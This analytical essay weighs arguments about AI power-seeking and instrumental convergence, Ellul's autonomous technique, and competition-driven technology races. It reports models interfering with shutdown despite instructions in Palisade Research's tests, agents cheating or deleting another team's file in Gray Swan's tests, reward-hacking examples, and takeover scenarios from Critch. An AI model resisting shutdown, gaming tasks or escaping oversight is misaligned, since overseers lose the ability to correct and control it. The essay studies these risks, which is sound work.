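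For much the same reason, Sia tends to choose actions that lead to more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, waiting is best four times in five, other things being equal. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette could lead to many more choices, so she is more likely to choose it if her desires are random.

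The roulette example depends on letting Sia care about every detail of what happens, including how many times she pulls the trigger. Gallow allows this because a real agent might care about such things. For example, a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop calculating to conquer humanity. But people mostly want machines for their results, and a machine built to produce results would have little reason to play roulette. Gallow mentions that training Sia for a task might make her more likely to want to do it. His findings therefore count heavily against the argument from random goals, but much less against the argument about the chess robot.

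He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

### What can we predict without knowing the goal?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a more modest version of the argument. He measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the agent's influence over outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose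 that position, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Gallow had complained that calling power useful is trivial if power means an ability the agent gets without giving anything up. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but thinks they explain several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it.

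Most real choices are less simple because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can get one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of ⅓ each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, which leaves the other three with ⅙ each.

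An agent that is easy to please might value three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. Its expected value is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only ⅚ if it raises the chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected value is ⅓ if it rules out a bad outcome and ½ if it raises the chance of the good one. We therefore can't say which power is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals.

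Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts much more about an AI system that has a good chance of dominating the world than about one that operates among many others of similar strength. In the second case, seeking power is risky and means giving up things the agent may want, as it does for most people now.

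This complicates the connection with the argument from competition. When rivals are evenly matched, developers have the strongest reasons to cut back on safety, but no AI system has much chance of gaining near-absolute power. A developer far ahead of its rivals would have more room to be careful, but a mistake in its system's goals would be far more dangerous.

Having power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

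### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that writers on AI risk move too quickly from the claim that power would be useful to agents with many different goals to the claim that those agents would pursue it. For the argument to end in catastrophe, the agents must also pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him too, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

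Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because states may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

In a partial reply, Tarsney grants that an AI system might dislike seeking power in itself, as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks, but argues that if we know nothing about its goals, the system is just as likely to enjoy it. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

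The reply works only if we know nothing about the system's goals, but developers work hard to shape them. The question is then how badly that work could fail. Thorstad describes several small failures. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He replies that these were simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

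That refusal is weak evidence, because it shows that the model can identify the right answer to an ethical question, but not what it would do during a long task. Many of the AI agents that cheated in Gray Swan's tests could probably also have explained why cheating is wrong. Thorstad's stronger argument is that none of the known failures comes close to the scale that a catastrophe would require.

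### Do trained models resist being switched off?

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but trained models rarely act optimally on complicated tasks, and nobody chooses a model's goals at random. A model may fail to notice that staying switched on would help it, or it may have learned from its training to stop when asked. Researchers have to test models to find out, because the theorems don't show whether either is true of a particular model.

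In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it interfered in 79 of 100.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a less alarming explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which was more important. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with a wider range of instructions. Some still interfered with the shutdown after being clearly told not to, in up to 97 per cent of runs, though the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

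Ambiguous instructions and instrumental convergence can both help explain why a model resists being shut down. A model that stays on because it thinks it should finish its maths problems is treating survival as a means to its task, as Omohundro's robot does. But the robot would resist even if it knew exactly what its owner wanted. A model that stops as soon as its instructions are clear differs from the robot in this respect, and it would be odd to call it power-seeking.

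The best way to tell the two apart would be to vary the task as well as the wording. If models stay on in order to finish their work, they should resist shutdown less when the work is already done or when another copy will finish it. If they value staying on for its own sake, neither change should make much difference. If they are only confused about which instruction takes priority, telling them clearly should stop the resistance, however much work is left.

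## Would technology keep advancing without rivals?

Ellul's account of technique, like the argument about Omohundro's chess robot, is meant to apply even without rivals. In the race model, by contrast, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, so a treaty that ended the rivalry would also end the pressure to skip precautions.

Ellul and the race argument could both be right, because his claim is about whether technology advances and the race argument is about how carefully people advance it. But Ellul also says that economics and politics don't condition technical progress. Rivalry between companies or states is economic and political, so if it drives much of that progress, this second claim is false.

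### Ellul on groups that refuse technique

Ellul gives rivalry a large role. On page 84 of *The Technological Society*, near the end of his discussion of automatism, he writes, "Only a technical force can be opposed to a technical force." He thinks a group without technique can't hold out against groups that have it, which makes technique a matter of life and death. His example is propaganda. He says culture, religion and education are no defence against it, so a country facing an enemy's propaganda has to produce its own.

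Dafoe cites this page, and it reads like an argument from competition. People here adopt the best method because someone will defeat them if they don't, whereas elsewhere in the discussion they adopt it simply because it is the best. The threat of defeat is a much better reason, but it requires an enemy.

Ellul could reply that the enemy's propaganda is itself a technique, so technique still forces the defender to respond. But a conflict starts with a political aim, the desire for another country's land or obedience, rather than with propaganda. If two neighbouring countries had no quarrel, one could ignore the other's superior artillery for centuries.

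Ellul could also say that self-augmentation supplies new techniques, while defeat only removes the people who refuse them. This answer is more promising because it makes rivalry responsible for the spread of techniques but not for their invention. He would still have to give up the claim that politics does not condition technique, since the spread of technique is a large part of what he set out to explain.

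### Dafoe's mechanism

In a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, Dafoe proposes military-economic adaptationism, the theory that military and economic competition keeps technology, and the societies that use it, on a narrow range of paths. Technology can then seem to have an inner logic, though the pressure comes from other societies.

The theory depends on three conditions. Societies must differ in their technologies and in how they organise themselves around those technologies. Some of these arrangements must make a society richer or stronger in war. And competition must be intense enough for those arrangements to spread at the expense of others.

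If all this holds, technology will develop towards wealth and military power even if nobody has chosen that direction. Societies will also reshape their laws, schools and working hours to suit the technologies that make them powerful. A society that puts some other ideal first will be at a disadvantage.

Farming may be an early example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, so farming may not have made their lives better. But it fed more people from the same land, so farmers could outnumber healthier foragers and push them off it.

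States rarely disappear, however, so a process that relied on eliminating them would be slow. Dafoe's answer is "vicarious selection", in which people anticipate which practices would fail under competition and change them before they do. Japan's leaders in the 1870s had seen what Western navies did to China, so they built railways and a European-style conscript army without first being conquered.

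Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it less like natural selection. Leaders who copy a rival out of fear are responding to an incentive they can see, as the companies in a race do. They might therefore agree to stop, which species evolving by natural selection cannot do. They can also misjudge what made the rival strong and copy the wrong thing, such as its uniforms instead of its tax system.

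### How choices can be free and the direction fixed

Dafoe thinks constructivists are right that people make real choices about particular inventions, and that determinists can also be right because they look at a different scale.

Suppose 50 small states refuse to adopt gunpowder, and in each decade one in five of the remaining refusers is conquered by a neighbour or gives in (the numbers are invented). A historian who studied a single decade would see four out of five refusers carry on as before and reasonably conclude that states were free to refuse. But after ten decades only about five of the 50 would be left (50 × 0.8¹⁰). Someone who compared the beginning and end of the century might call gunpowder inevitable, and would be describing the same events just as accurately as the historian.

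Some choices also have little effect on a state's strength. Competition doesn't constrain the colour of a government's trains or the style of its stations, but it does push a government to build railways if its neighbours can use theirs to move an army to the border in three days. Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a more general one, in which many kinds of pressure select among technologies. Where war and trade matter less than taste or professional pride, the general theory allows for the outcomes that constructivists describe.

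Ellul never explained who decides which results matter when people compare methods, and Dafoe's theory would fill this gap. Under strong competition, nobody has to decide. The results that matter are the ones that keep a company solvent or an army able to fight, and companies and armies that judge methods by other results lose.

But Ellul could accept this help from Dafoe's theory only by narrowing his own claim. Technique would be autonomous only where competition was strong, so a monopoly, an isolated island or a world with one government might escape it. Competition would also push technique towards power, which isn't the same as efficiency. A more efficient way of pruning roses doesn't help anyone win a war, so Dafoe's theory gives us no reason to expect gardeners who like the old way to give it up.

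### Kaczynski's rival systems

Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician who became a terrorist, made a cruder version of the argument. He murdered three people with home-made bombs and left several others with lifelong injuries. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, recounts that in 1995 he sent a manifesto to two American newspapers and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. Members of his family recognised his style of argument and contacted the police. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) records that he received a life sentence without parole in 1998.

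Kaczynski owed a good deal to Ellul. Sean Fleming, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded that Kaczynski's ideas came from Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, UnHerd reports. According to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), Kaczynski also corresponded with Ellul, who never became an anti-technology radical himself.

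The argument about rivalry is Kaczynski's, not Ellul's. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he defined a self-propagating system as one that "tends to promote its own survival and propagation", either by growing or by giving rise to new systems with some of its traits. The definition covers animals and groups such as wolf packs, and he extended it to human organisations, including companies and states.

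In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) argues that natural selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage and ignore the long term. He imagines rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that cut down the most trees can grow more food and raise bigger armies, so a kingdom that spares its forest for later generations will fall to one that doesn't. Modern transport and communication let such systems spread across the planet, so he expects their competition to destroy the biosphere.

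The example of the kingdoms depends on timing. If the bare soil washes away within five years and wars come once every fifty years, the careless kingdom starves before it can conquer anyone. Foresight is a disadvantage in competition only when the contest comes before the damage, or when the damage falls on somebody else. Climate change fits this description well, but a factory that keeps poisoning its own workers may not.

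Kaczynski concluded that revolutionaries should bring down the whole technological system. The argument neither excuses his murders nor supports his revolution. The survivors of a collapse would still live in rival groups, and the first group to rebuild its factories would have an advantage over the rest.

His claim that self-propagating systems also form inside larger ones does matter for the race argument, because it implies that rivalry might continue even if states stopped competing. A world government would still have ministries competing for bigger budgets. A country's army already competes with its navy, and laboratories within one company compete for computers.

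### Two centuries of measurements

Kaczynski and Dafoe both argue mostly from examples and general theory. The political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad tested a related idea quantitatively in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods, while nearly all countries are slow to adopt them in others.

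They begin with a mathematical model of a government deciding how strongly to support a new technology. Call its support s, from 0 (it blocks the technology) to 1. Firms that have invested in the old technology reward the government for holding the new one back, while consumers reward it for letting the new one in. There is also some chance, p, of a dispute with another country, and technology helps to win disputes. In equilibrium the government chooses the s that gives the highest value of

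3V(s, τ) + f(s) + c(s)

Here f is the technology's benefit to firms, which falls as s rises, and c is its benefit to consumers, which rises with s. V is the value of the country's security, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all want the country to survive. The competitiveness of the world, τ (tau), equals p divided by γ (gamma), which measures how widely countries differ in strength.

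Milner and Solstad prove that support for technology increases with τ. One reason is that a government cares more about winning when it expects more disputes. The other is that a small improvement matters most between near equals. Better shoes can decide a close race, but not one between an Olympic sprinter and a child. So when power is more evenly spread, governments have more to gain from new technology and firms have less reason to oppose it.

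To measure how unevenly power is spread, they use each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. If there are n states and xᵢ is the share of state i, then

concentration = √[(sum of all xᵢ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The result is 0 if every state has the same share and 1 if one state has everything. Take two states with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82. Subtracting ½ leaves 0.32, dividing by ½ gives 0.64, and the square root is 0.8. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the same steps give 0.2.

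Milner and Solstad count how many units of 20 technologies each country used per person, and how fast that number grew each year. Their *Online Appendix* lists all 20, including tractors, telephones, ships, electricity and cash machines. The data cover nearly 160 countries over almost two centuries, with more than 90,000 observations. Milner and Solstad stop counting a technology when its use starts to fall in the country that uses it most, so that a country doesn't look backward for sending fewer telegrams because it has telephones.

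### Faster adoption in a more divided world

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. At the average concentration of 0.28, the number of units of a technology per person, such as telephones, grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) lower, at 0.24, the number grew by 5.6 per cent a year. At that faster rate, the number of telephones per person would double in a little over 12 years instead of a little over 16.

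This effect was larger than that of a typical change in a country's level of democracy, a civil war, or a war with another state. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Some of this may be due to other trends, since the estimated effect on the worldwide pace shrinks by about a third when Milner and Solstad allow for the spread of democracy.

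The details fit their explanation quite well. The effect grows by about 20 per cent when they leave out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict. It is also slightly larger when they measure power without a country's share of the world's steel and energy. Including those shares could make the argument circular, because they already reflect the country's technology.

They also ask which change came first. A *Granger test* checks whether past values of one thing help predict another, beyond what the second thing's own past predicts. Past concentration helped predict later adoption in every version of the test, but past adoption did not help predict later concentration. Such a test can't prove a cause, since a falling barometer also predicts rain without causing it. But the result counts against the possibility that new technology produced the pattern by itself by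 spreading power around, at least over a few years.

### Twenty-five years without a railway

The same study contains some of the best evidence against automatism. Milner and Solstad stress that people with money or jobs in an old technology usually resist the new one, and that governments often help them. They cite the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who estimated that lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

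Sweden's railways show how this worked. For more than 25 years, parliament debated state funding for railways and rejected it each time. A count with royal permission tried to build them with private money in the 1840s and failed. Opponents warned that trains might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Yet railways would cut the cost of freight by more than half, and everyone involved could read about Britain's.

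Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. It was more than a thousand miles away, but it ended a long period of peace among the great powers and made Swedes feel less safe. Parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The Swedes had learned nothing new about the technology, since the military use of railways had been known and undisputed for years. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building railways.

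Automatism predicts that Sweden would build railways as soon as people knew they were the best method. Sweden instead took another quarter of a century, and rivalry among other countries helped to end the delay. Ellul could call the landowners a mere obstacle, since the railways did come in the end. But then the theory doesn't predict when a method will be adopted, and Swedes who died before 1850 never saw its prediction come true.

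The case supports Milner and Solstad's explanation based on fear better than their measure, concentration. Concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which by their estimates would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war seems to have frightened parliament far more than any gradual change in the balance of power did.

### What the measure misses

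Concentration of power is an odd measure of rivalry in some periods, especially the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union held so much of the world's power that the period counts as less competitive. Milner and Solstad's separate estimate for the Cold War years also suggests that technology adoption was slower, by nearly two percentage points a year. Yet the two superpowers raced each other to build missiles and reach the Moon.

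A sensible explanation is that two leading powers can compete fiercely while smaller countries, which make up most of the data, see little point in trying to catch up. Milner and Solstad also point out that the superpowers worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Their measure therefore captures how widely competitive pressure is spread rather than how hard the leaders push each other. A close race between two AI companies, or between the United States and China, would barely register as competition if the rest of the world fell far behind.

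Their check on the measure is also weaker than it first appears. The world had many more military disputes when power was less concentrated, but that total can also change with the number of states. The share of states that entered a dispute allows for this, and concentration accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in that share.

The study provides little evidence about invention. Milner and Solstad chose to examine how technologies spread because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. In a footnote, they report finding no link between concentration and the invention of the 20 technologies, whose dates were fairly evenly spaced.

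This gives Ellul some support, since we would expect it if techniques grew out of earlier techniques and rivalry only affected how fast people adopted them. But 20 inventions is a very small sample, and a measure that treats the Cold War as quiet would miss anything it contributed to invention. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, whom the study quotes, concluded from his own research on innovation that competition between states was its most powerful cause.

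### What a world without rivals would have to show

Milner and Solstad's results show that rivalry greatly changes how fast technology spreads, so Ellul was wrong to say that politics doesn't condition technical progress. But if we follow their estimate in the other direction, to a concentration of 0.32, adoption slows without stopping. The number of units per person still grows by about 2.9 per cent a year, and doubles in 24 years.

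We can't tell from these data what would happen in a world with a single power, because the observed concentration ranges only from 0.22 to 0.42. In their simplest worldwide estimate, yearly growth is 13.2 per cent minus 35.2 times the concentration, so it reaches zero at a concentration of 0.375. At 1, where one state has everything, the same formula gives growth of −22 per cent, equivalent to people giving up about a fifth of their tractors every year. Even within the observed range, the estimate fits some years poorly. The sharpest rises in concentration came after major wars, but adoption was unusually fast in the five years after each world war, perhaps because people were rebuilding.

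People also adopt technology for reasons unrelated to rivalry. In October 1846 a dentist in Boston showed that ether could keep a patient unconscious during surgery, and by December surgeons in London were using it. Some of them may have wanted to be ahead of their colleagues, but the main reason was surely to spare patients pain. In a peaceful world under one government, people would still want relief from pain and boredom, and engineers would still be curious.

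This is a problem for the strongest form of Dafoe's view, but it doesn't support Ellul's. If people adopt ether because they want less pain, their wants are directing technology, which Ellul denied. Continued progress in a world without rivals would show that competition isn't necessary for progress, but not that technique is autonomous.

To show that technology would keep advancing without rivals, we would need a world with no rivalry at any level, including between companies and between departments. Otherwise, Kaczynski's point about competition would apply. The world would have to stay that way for a generation or two, because a laboratory founded in wartime can keep its staff and habits long after the war. People would also have to keep adopting more efficient methods that most of them disliked, even though those who profited from the old methods objected and no rival could take advantage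 of a refusal.

No society has met these conditions, so Ellul's claim has not been tested directly. The race argument is easier to test because it predicts that developers would become more careful as well as slower when competition eases. If AI developers agreed to slow down and could verify each other's compliance, they should spend more time on safety, even if they kept inventing. If a developer still skipped precautions when it had no competitors and its customers were willing to wait, its behavior would need another explanation, such as ignorance of the danger, impatience, or the habit of mind that Ellul described.

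## Is it a system or an agent that escapes control?

If a developer with no rivals still skipped precautions out of habit, Heystee would say that nobody had been in control of the work to begin with. In Heystee's view, people who warn about rogue AI are wrong to expect the threat to come from a particular machine, to assume that people still steer technology, and to place the danger in the future. Ellul thought that people had already stopped steering technology by 1954, and that a whole society's way of doing things had escaped control, rather than any one machine.

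Bostrom discusses confining an AI system as a safeguard, so that it can't affect the outside world. Heystee allows that a superintelligence might run on computers all over the world and still be a definite thing that people could try to confine. Nobody can confine technique, because it includes the methods they would use to do so.

The description fits Bostrom's book better than it fits people who worry about AI in general. Heystee also relies on a report by the Center for AI Safety, citing its pages on how the drive for success may override safety in AI development. That danger already exists and doesn't come from a single machine, so the Center did not make all three mistakes.

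### Two ways of losing control

Heystee calls technique out of control but not rogue. Something is out of control, in Heystee's sense, if it behaves in a way that is "counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. A *rogue* machine is also antagonistic, meaning that it frustrates people and they know it. Technique isn't antagonistic in this way, because schools train people to take part in it, its products please them, and they come to want the things it can supply. The few who choose an inefficient life end up on the margins, where they don't threaten it.

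This creates a problem for the definition. Suppose an accountant likes his job, his car and his television. If technique shaped these wants and then satisfied them, it isn't working against his purposes. Heystee would have to say that the accountant has other interests he doesn't know about. That may be true, since people are often wrong about what is good for them, but it requires an account of their real interests, which Heystee doesn't give. Bostrom doesn't need one, because turning the planet into paperclips would be bad for people by almost any standard, including their own.

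The two kinds of loss of control also differ in what recovery would require. In Ellul's account, people no longer want to take back control. If everyone came to want a less efficient life, and knew that everyone else did too, his technological society would start to change immediately, though slowly, because cities would still need food. Companies in an AI race could then stop too, if they could check on one another. But Bostrom's superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips would keep making them even if everyone wanted it to stop.

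Heystee therefore goes too far in suggesting that the future Bostrom warns of "is in fact our present". Heystee is more careful in the rest of the paper, accepting that a rogue superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and mainly objecting that such warnings make people think they are in control now. The two losses of control are also linked, because a society that can't decide to slow down is more likely to build the machine that Bostrom fears.

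### Does Ellul treat technique as a person?

Critics often object that Ellul writes about an abstraction as if it were a person. Heystee reads this as vivid shorthand and tries to avoid it by writing about people who carry out technical operations instead, but admits that this isn't always possible, especially when discussing autonomy.

Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous, so it would be a problem for his argument if this conclusion could not be restated as a claim about people. But it can be. His statement that technique "tolerates no judgment from without" might become "people who run technical organisations ignore moral objections to efficient methods". Anyone can look for exceptions to this claim, such as a hospital ethics committee that turns down a promising trial. The claim may still be true of most organisations most of the time, but it no longer makes this behaviour sound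 inevitable.

The objection therefore doesn't refute Ellul. Economists can say that the market raised the price of bread without implying that the market has a will. But this shorthand makes it easy to forget that a general pattern has exceptions.

### A test for agency

Whether something really is an agent need not depend on how people write about it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, propose an experimental test for finding the agents in a complicated system. Roughly, something counts as an agent if it would act differently on learning that its actions had different effects.

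A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe may stop the water completely, but it isn't there to stop the water, and it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on a patch of ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but one time in four it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

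0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is only 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start going left. That change in its behaviour is the evidence that it is an agent.

The same method can separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenters hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it wanted to reach the right-hand side only to get the cheese.

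Whether something is an agent can depend on what one counts as part of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they conclude that when an AI system learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished system generally isn't, because its behaviour no longer adapts.

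### A model, a company and technique

Kenton and colleagues don't apply their test to language models at work, or to anything as large as technique. The following analysis extends it to those cases, and they might not accept the results.

An AI agent built on a trained language model might be asked to free some disk space and told that the delete command on this computer only moves files to another folder on the same disk. A capable agent will look for a different command, even though nobody has retrained it. Strictly speaking, it hasn't adapted, because the same fixed rule still turns what it reads into what it does. But one could say much the same about a person who hears the news and changes plans. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell people about such changes in ordinary language, and this is now true of AI agents too. A trained model can therefore pass the test for the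 length of a task, but that doesn't show that it has any goal that outlasts the task.

A company passes easily, as the example of the firm's prices suggests. But the test may reveal a goal that isn't the official one. The American armed forces went on bombing North Vietnam after analysts had found no measurable effect on its support for the war in the South. If that effect had been the only aim, the news should have changed what they did. A drop in the number of bridges they destroyed might well have changed it. In that case the count had become the goal, which is a case of what Winner calls reverse adaptation. (The government also hoped to push the North into negotiating, so it had other reasons to continue.)

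The test is hard to set up for technique as a whole, because one has to decide what its actions are and what it might want. Suppose it acts through everyone who adopts a new method, and that it wants to grow. A firm that keeps a better process secret earns more money but slows the spread of technique. If technique were such an agent, we would expect the secrecy to end once this effect became known. The effect is well known, but firms still keep their secrets because they care about profit. Some governments and laboratories do want technical progress and change their plans to get more of it, but they are agents in their own right.

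Selection among firms is a better reason to call technique an agent. If a method became unprofitable, the firms that used it would shrink, and after some years the method would be rare, as if an agent had abandoned it. Kenton and colleagues often include the process that creates a system when they judge whether it is an agent, so a competitive economy might pass their test. But the economy would be responding to profit rather than to the growth of technique, and it would respond only after the losses had occurred, whereas an agent can avoid a loss that it expects.

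Technique can therefore be out of control without being an agent, so we needn't fear that it will behave well only while it is being inspected, as an AI agent might. But we also can't offer it a bargain, as we could with an agent.

### Ellul and Azaïs on thinking machines

Ellul did not think a computer could be intelligent. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, report his reasons from *The Technological Bluff*. He thought imagination, spontaneity, dreams, fears and desires were part of intelligence because they provoke people to think, and that a computer has none of them. A computer can store data and make predictions, but human predictions are "mixed with fears and hopes".

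In late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ellul was wrong if he meant that computers could never do work that takes intelligence. He may instead have meant that nothing without fears and desires should be called intelligent. No achievement could disprove that claim, but it is no reason to think AI is safe, because Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop someone unplugging it even though it doesn't fear death.

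Ellul's remark about what provokes thought is more interesting. A program with no desires might have nothing to think about until someone gave it a task. But people now give AI agents tasks all day, and a task may be enough to provoke thought.

Seron and Fynes apply Ellul to software that translates sign language. Signers convey meaning with their gaze, face and rhythm as well as their hands. If the software recognises only a sequence of separate gestures, Deaf people may learn to sign in a flatter way that it can follow. This reverse adaptation wouldn't depend on whether the software was intelligent. Better software might reduce the problem, though, so it isn't as inevitable as Seron and Fynes suggest.

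Azaïs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, uses Ellul to attack the idea of an artificial mind. He argues that the story of a machine that wakes up and turns on its makers hides the technical system people already live in. The story moves the loss of control into the future and makes it sound supernatural, so that nobody can do anything about it. Meanwhile, software helps to recruit workers, trade shares and speed up court decisions, and people come to see themselves as something to measure and calculate.

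Ellul had similarly argued that frightening science fiction reassures people about technology, because real technology looks harmless by comparison. In a passage that Azaïs quotes, Ellul says that technology's independent motion lies in the unplanned growth of the system, not in an "uprising of the robots".

Azaïs may be right that the story distracts people, but it can still be true. He associates a truly autonomous AI with consciousness, and his doubts about machine consciousness may be justified. But neither Omohundro's argument nor the test for agency requires consciousness, and the agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests didn't have to be conscious to do it.

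He also suggests that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, since a technique is an operation that people carry out to get a result. This counts against his own use of Ellul, because if he is right, Ellul's theory doesn't cover the machine that Bostrom fears. Ellul explains why people adopt efficient methods, but not what a machine would do if it were extremely efficient at something nobody wanted.

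### Organisations that outlive their purpose

A large organisation is both a system and, by the test above, an agent. Winner describes ways that organisations reshape their surroundings, and some of these match the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A firm that buys its suppliers is acquiring resources. One that wins over its regulator is protecting its ability to keep operating, as a machine might by disabling its off switch.

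Winner and Bostrom differ about goals. Bostrom expects an agent to protect its final goal, but NASA, Winner's example, looked for new goals after the Moon landings, as if its mission were only a means to survival. This was probably because its staff also wanted interesting jobs and a salary, which another mission could provide.

This makes an organisation easier to redirect than Bostrom's machine. A government can often end a programme with little resistance by giving its staff a new one, but making staples wouldn't satisfy a machine's goal of making paperclips. However, some AI systems might be more like NASA. If developers kept only the systems that stayed useful as needs changed, they might end up with systems that readily took on new goals and resisted only being shut down.

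### Processes that run whoever fills the roles

Some alignment researchers also consider more than individual machines. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will soon catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away.

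Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, commented, as tkgilbert, that the important decisions in such a process are "better explained through reference to roles" than to particular agents. To understand a market, for example, you would ask whether there is a monopoly or a union before asking what any particular firm might do.

Critch's main story is about companies that use AI to replace their managers. Those that automate become faster, and the others have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without human workers. They sell people excellent goods at low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies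 then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

In other versions, AI replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate instead of being left behind. The ending is the same because all of them involve competition to produce more. Critch calls this pressure a control loop, meaning something that keeps a process on course when its details change. He also describes two countries that each promise to destroy the other if attacked. One side's detection system gives a false alarm, and everyone dies. The outcome is much the same whether a machine launches the missiles or an officer launches them on a machine's advice.

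These stories illustrate what Critch means, but they aren't evidence that real processes are so hard to divert, since he chose the endings. The story of the companies also depends partly on the machines having bad goals. If each company's AI cared about what its owners wanted, it's hard to see why it would let them run out of water. Competition might explain the early stages, because a board could tell its AI to stop asking for approval once rival boards had done so. But Critch also writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque results of training, tuned for productive business practices, so his system-level disaster includes the alignment problem. He accepts that both descriptions can be correct, and he wants to give AI systems better goals and also reduce the pressure to compete.

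As in Ellul's account, nobody plans the outcome, individuals are easy to replace, and people enjoy the products at each step. Critch declines to treat such processes as agents because he thinks it would cause confusion, and so he avoids the objection that Ellul invites.

But Critch names the pressure that drives the process, so he can suggest reducing it, whereas Ellul attributes the process to a general drive for efficiency. Critch also thinks some of these processes are good and that people can design more like them. One proposal he likes is a market in which companies would compete to supply better ways of regulating AI. Ellul would probably see this as one more technique.

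### Gradual disempowerment

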